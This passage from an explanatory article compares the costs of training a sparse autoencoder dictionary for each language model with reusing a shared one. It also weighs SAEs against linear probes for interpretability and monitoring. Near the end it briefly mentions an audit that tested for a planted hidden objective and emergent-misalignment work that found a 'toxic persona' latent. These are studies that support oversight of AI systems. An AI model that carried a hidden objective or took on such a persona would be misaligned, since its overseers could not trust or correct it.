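| Labels re-checked in each model | Saving, attachment uses the same text | Models to break even | Saving, attachment uses a tenth of the text | Models to break even |
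|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $56,700 | 5 | $72,300 | 4 |
| 50% | $28,800 | 9 | $44,400 | 6 |
| 80% | $7,950 | 30 | $23,600 | 11 |
| 100% | −$6,000 | never | $9,650 | 25 |

Both the savings and the investment are now large enough to matter. If attaching a model takes only a tenth of the text, reuse can cost less than a separate dictionary for each model even when people re-check every label, provided that 25 models share the dictionary.

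### Is the saving one to two orders of magnitude?

Puri and colleagues estimate that Atlas-Alignment makes interpreting a new model ten to a hundred times cheaper. They don't publish a breakdown, but readers can roughly reconstruct one from their token counts. They fit the map on about 15 million tokens and write that existing pipelines typically process billions.

| Dedicated SAE used for comparison | Training text | Relative to 15 million tokens |
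|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 4–16 billion tokens | 270–1,070 times as much |
| Baseline SAE in the Wu and Che audit | 400 million tokens | 27 times as much |
| Dedicated SAE in the SharedSAE experiments | 3.9 million positions | About a quarter as much |

The claim is understated for the first comparison, about right for the second and wrong for the third. The atlas method could probably work with less text. With 50,000 passages, or 1.5 million tokens, the retrieval score dropped only from 0.97 to 0.94. Even the smallest dedicated SAEs in the table used more text. Running the passages through the atlas model as well adds about a third to the computation for an 8-billion-parameter model, since the atlas model has only about 2.6 billion parameters.

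The saving also depends on how many labels are re-checked. If checking accounts for nearly all of the labelling cost, re-checking 1 per cent of the labels costs about a hundredth as much as labelling from scratch, and re-checking 10 per cent costs about a tenth as much. Re-checking all of them saves almost nothing. The estimate is therefore reasonable for someone who accepts at least nine labels in ten without re-checking them.

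The comparison leaves out the cost of the atlas, which Google had already paid for, and the work of checking whether the labels hold in the new model. It also treats the two methods as if they did the same job, but Atlas-Alignment only finds and steers concepts that the user already has in mind. The saving is probably real for that narrower purpose. Somebody who needs a full list of active latents saves nothing, because they still have to train an SAE or attach the model to the atlas in another way.

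### A cheap attachment can be expensive to use

Wu and Che report an even larger difference in training text. In their audit of Mistral, the new decoder needed 52,622 token positions and the residual dictionary needed 360 transcripts. The dedicated SAE and the crosscoder each used 400 million tokens, about 7,600 times as many as the decoder alone.

This count excludes the atlas, which was trained on 150 million tokens passed through four models with 31 billion parameters in total. Running the models takes most of the computation, so one can compare the options by multiplying tokens by parameters. By this measure, making the atlas takes 1.7 times as much computation as making one dedicated SAE, so the atlas breaks even at the second audit. But the dedicated SAE was trained on more than twice as much text as the atlas, even though it had only 4,096 latents, a sixteenth as many. If it had also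 used 150 million tokens, the atlas would need five audits to break even.

Using the atlas also takes computation that the break-even formula doesn't include, because the four panel models have to process every input. After about 90 million tokens of use, running the panel has taken more computation than processing the 400 million tokens for the dedicated SAE. An audit of a few thousand transcripts will stay well below that number, but a monitor that processes every conversation on a popular service would pass it quickly. Every reply would also have to wait for five models instead of one.

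SharedSAE and the Universal Activation Bus avoid this problem because they can run on the new model alone. They need extra computation earlier, when the original models provide the targets for the attachment.

### Too few models to share the cost

The break-even numbers apply only if every model can reuse the shared dictionary. In the test by Kim and colleagues, only four of nine candidates passed the linear screen. Rejecting a model takes little compute, but each rejected model still needs its own dictionary.

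If the same proportion of future models passes, a suite that needs nine attached models to break even would need about 20 candidates. A group that studies four new models a year would wait five years, and by then the founding models would probably lack many of the abilities that people want to study. If the group re-checks only 10 per cent of the labels, it needs five attached models and 11 candidates, which would take nearly three years. Trained encoders and decoders might attach some models that fail a linear test, which would shorten the wait.

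For a single layer of a small model, how long the dictionary stays useful matters less. It recovers its cost after two or three models, and the maintainers lose only a few hundred dollars if it becomes outdated sooner than expected.

High-stakes uses can also remove the saving, but only if they require someone to validate the whole dictionary. Under the earlier assumptions, a safety team that relies on 20 latents can have people label and rate them for about $80 per model. This hardly affects the comparison, because automated checking of the full dictionary costs more. If a regulator wanted evidence for all 32,768 labels in each model, $r$ would rise to 100 per cent and the models could share only the work of writing the labels.

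### Cheaper labels leave less to save

New methods are making labels cheaper, partly by letting a model describe its own latents. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) keep a language model frozen and train only a tiny adapter. The adapter turns a latent's direction $h$ into a vector that the model can read as if it were a word in the prompt:

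$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

The model then generates a description of that "word". For Llama 3.1 8B, the adapter has 4,097 parameters, which are the single number $\alpha$ and the 4,096 entries of $b$. Training uses existing pairs of directions and labels, such as those from a public SAE.

Training reduced the prediction error on labels outside the training set from 4.83 to 1.79. A full matrix with 16.8 million parameters did slightly better, at 1.74, but Pepper and colleagues warn that such large adapters can overfit badly. The vector $b$ accounted for about 85 per cent of the improvement, although it is the same for every latent. It seems mainly to determine what kind of answer the model gives. When the training labels were all in capitals, $b$ carried that style, while the latent's direction still supplied the subject.

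The adapter's labels can be better than the ones it was trained on. One latent had the automatic label "The assistant should complete a code snippet", and the model without the adapter described it as a small hill. With the adapter, the model described it as definitions of event listeners and callback functions. This label scored 100 per cent in a test of whether a label matches the latent's behaviour.

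That last answer was fluent but completely wrong, and training the adapter does not eliminate such errors. For roughly three in ten of 3,243 latents, the trained adapter gave no good label at any of the six input strengths tried. Without training, the proportion was about half. The labels therefore still need checking, which already accounts for 98 per cent of the price of automated labelling. The method also needs labelled directions to start with, which a shared dictionary could supply.

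Another approach is to reuse the explainer across models instead of the dictionary. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural-language autoencoders, in which a verbalizer describes an activation in words and another part tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Kim and colleagues took a verbalizer made for Qwen2.5-7B, attached that model to the Universal Activation Bus, and gave the verbalizer translated activations from five other models.

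The descriptions were tested with a classifier that had learned to recognise nine kinds of text, such as mathematics or refusals, from the verbalizer's descriptions of Qwen2.5's own activations. It was right for 95 per cent of new descriptions from Qwen2.5, 88 to 94 per cent from the Bus's four original models, and 85 per cent from OLMo, which was added later. A user who saw only the average score would not know that nearly all of OLMo's drop in accuracy came from texts with positive or negative sentiment, where the classifier was right for only 6 per cent. A probe on the shared vectors could easily identify sentiment in OLMo, so the information was in the vectors but was lost when they were turned into descriptions.

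A linear map can also let one model's explainer describe single latents from another model. In a small test with 45 latents from Qwen2.5-7B, a map fitted on 1,000 sentences moved their directions into the activation space of Gemma 3 27B, and Gemma's verbalizer described them. Its descriptions were clearly closer to those Qwen's own verbalizer gave for the same latents than to descriptions of unrelated latents. But it described a latent for preparing food as one for preparing mushrooms, and nobody would notice that error without the original label.

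If writing and checking labels both became ten times cheaper while training costs stayed the same, reuse would save much less. With 10 per cent re-checking and the same text for attachment, the saving on the 42-layer suite would fall from $56,700 to about $5,700 per model. The break-even number would rise from 5 models to 31, because the joint training would still cost as much as before. For the single-layer dictionary, the break-even number would stay at two, but the saving would be only $34. If labels keep getting cheaper, the case for reuse will increasingly depend on cheaper attachment and on the value of comparing models through the same latents.

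### Is the dictionary worth having?

These cost comparisons assume that people would otherwise train a dictionary for each model, but many tasks may not require any dictionary. For example, a linear probe trained only on examples with and without a known concept can detect that concept.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes that use SAE latents with ordinary methods on 113 classification datasets. The tests covered conditions where SAEs might be expected to help, including little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods did not consistently improve results. Some ordinary methods also matched SAEs at spotting flawed datasets and misleading correlations.

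Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025). The team tested how well probes recognised harmful intent in user prompts, including prompts of a different kind from the training examples. Linear probes did very well on both kinds of prompt, while probes restricted to a few SAE latents did clearly worse on the unfamiliar kind. Training SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team made SAE research a lower priority but still considered SAEs a useful tool. Google released the second Gemma Scope suite later that year.

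These results are a serious objection to using a dictionary to monitor for known problems. Sharing the dictionary doesn't answer it, because probes take few resources to train and can be shared too. Kim and colleagues trained one probe for each of nine concepts on shared vectors from four models, using 200 labelled texts per concept. These probes had an average AUROC of 0.966 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.963 for probes trained separately for each model. The shared probes scored 0.959 when applied unchanged to OLMo, although the one for social bias fell to 0.853.

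At 20 seconds a text, labelling 200 texts costs about $33. A user with three or four known concepts would spend less on probes than on automated labels for a 32,768-latent dictionary, and could still use the probes on every compatible model. The experiment did not test SAE-based detectors on the same concepts, so it can't show which method is more accurate. It does show that probes, like dictionaries, can be paid for once and reused across models.

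The main reply is that probes and SAEs have different uses. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, accept that SAEs may be a poor choice when the user already knows what to look for. They argue that SAEs are useful when the user doesn't know, because nobody can collect examples of a concept they haven't thought of.

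The evidence for this reply is encouraging but limited. In the work on emergent misalignment, a dictionary led OpenAI's researchers to the "toxic persona" latent, which they had not specified in advance. The crosscoder latent for copyright refusals was also unexpected. But in Wu and Che's planted-objective test, the transcripts already revealed the objective. A convincing test would compare how well people find an unknown problem with and without a dictionary, given the same amount of time.

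Explainers that need no dictionary during use are starting to become an alternative to dictionaries. Pepper and colleagues gave a model 500 questions that require an unspoken intermediate step. One asks for the country where the poet who wrote *Twenty Love Poems and a Song of Despair* was born, and the model answers "Chile" without mentioning Pablo Neruda. Descriptions written with the trained adapter mentioned the missing name for 91 per cent of the questions, compared with 56 per cent without training.

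The team searched many layers and tokens to get that result, and only about 4 per cent of the descriptions contained the name. A user who did not already know the answer would have to pick it out from many others. An SAE gives a shorter list, and each latent keeps the same number every time, so latents are easier to count and compare. That is probably the best remaining argument for a dictionary, and it is stronger when several models share the numbering.

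### Choosing an approach

When only a few latents matter, people can label them by hand. At the assumed $4 for writing and rating each label, the $421 for a fully automated dictionary would pay for about 105 labels. This still requires an SAE, whether dedicated, public or shared, but its other latents can stay unlabelled.

| Situation | Suggested approach | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One or two small models, one layer | Dedicated SAE | Training takes hours at most, and reuse saves little |
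| A fine-tuned copy whose activations are close to the original's | Reuse the original SAE unchanged | There is nothing to attach, but the SAE needs a test on chat text |
| Many compatible models that people want to compare | Reuse through a shared dictionary | The latents and earlier analyses keep their numbers |
| A dictionary with labels written by people | Reuse | It pays from the second model even with full re-checking |
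| Finding or steering a concept in a new model family | Reuse through a linear map to a public dictionary | The user doesn't need a full list of active latents |
| A model that fails to attach, or has many new abilities | Dedicated SAE | The old dictionary would miss too much |
| Every label needs validation in every model | Dedicated SAE | Re-checking costs nearly as much as automated labelling from scratch |
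| A safety claim that rests on a few latents | Hand-label those latents in each model | Full human checks are affordable for a small number |
| Monitoring a known behaviour | Linear probe, with a few hand-labelled latents if an explanation is needed | Probes are cheaper and have usually been at least as accurate |
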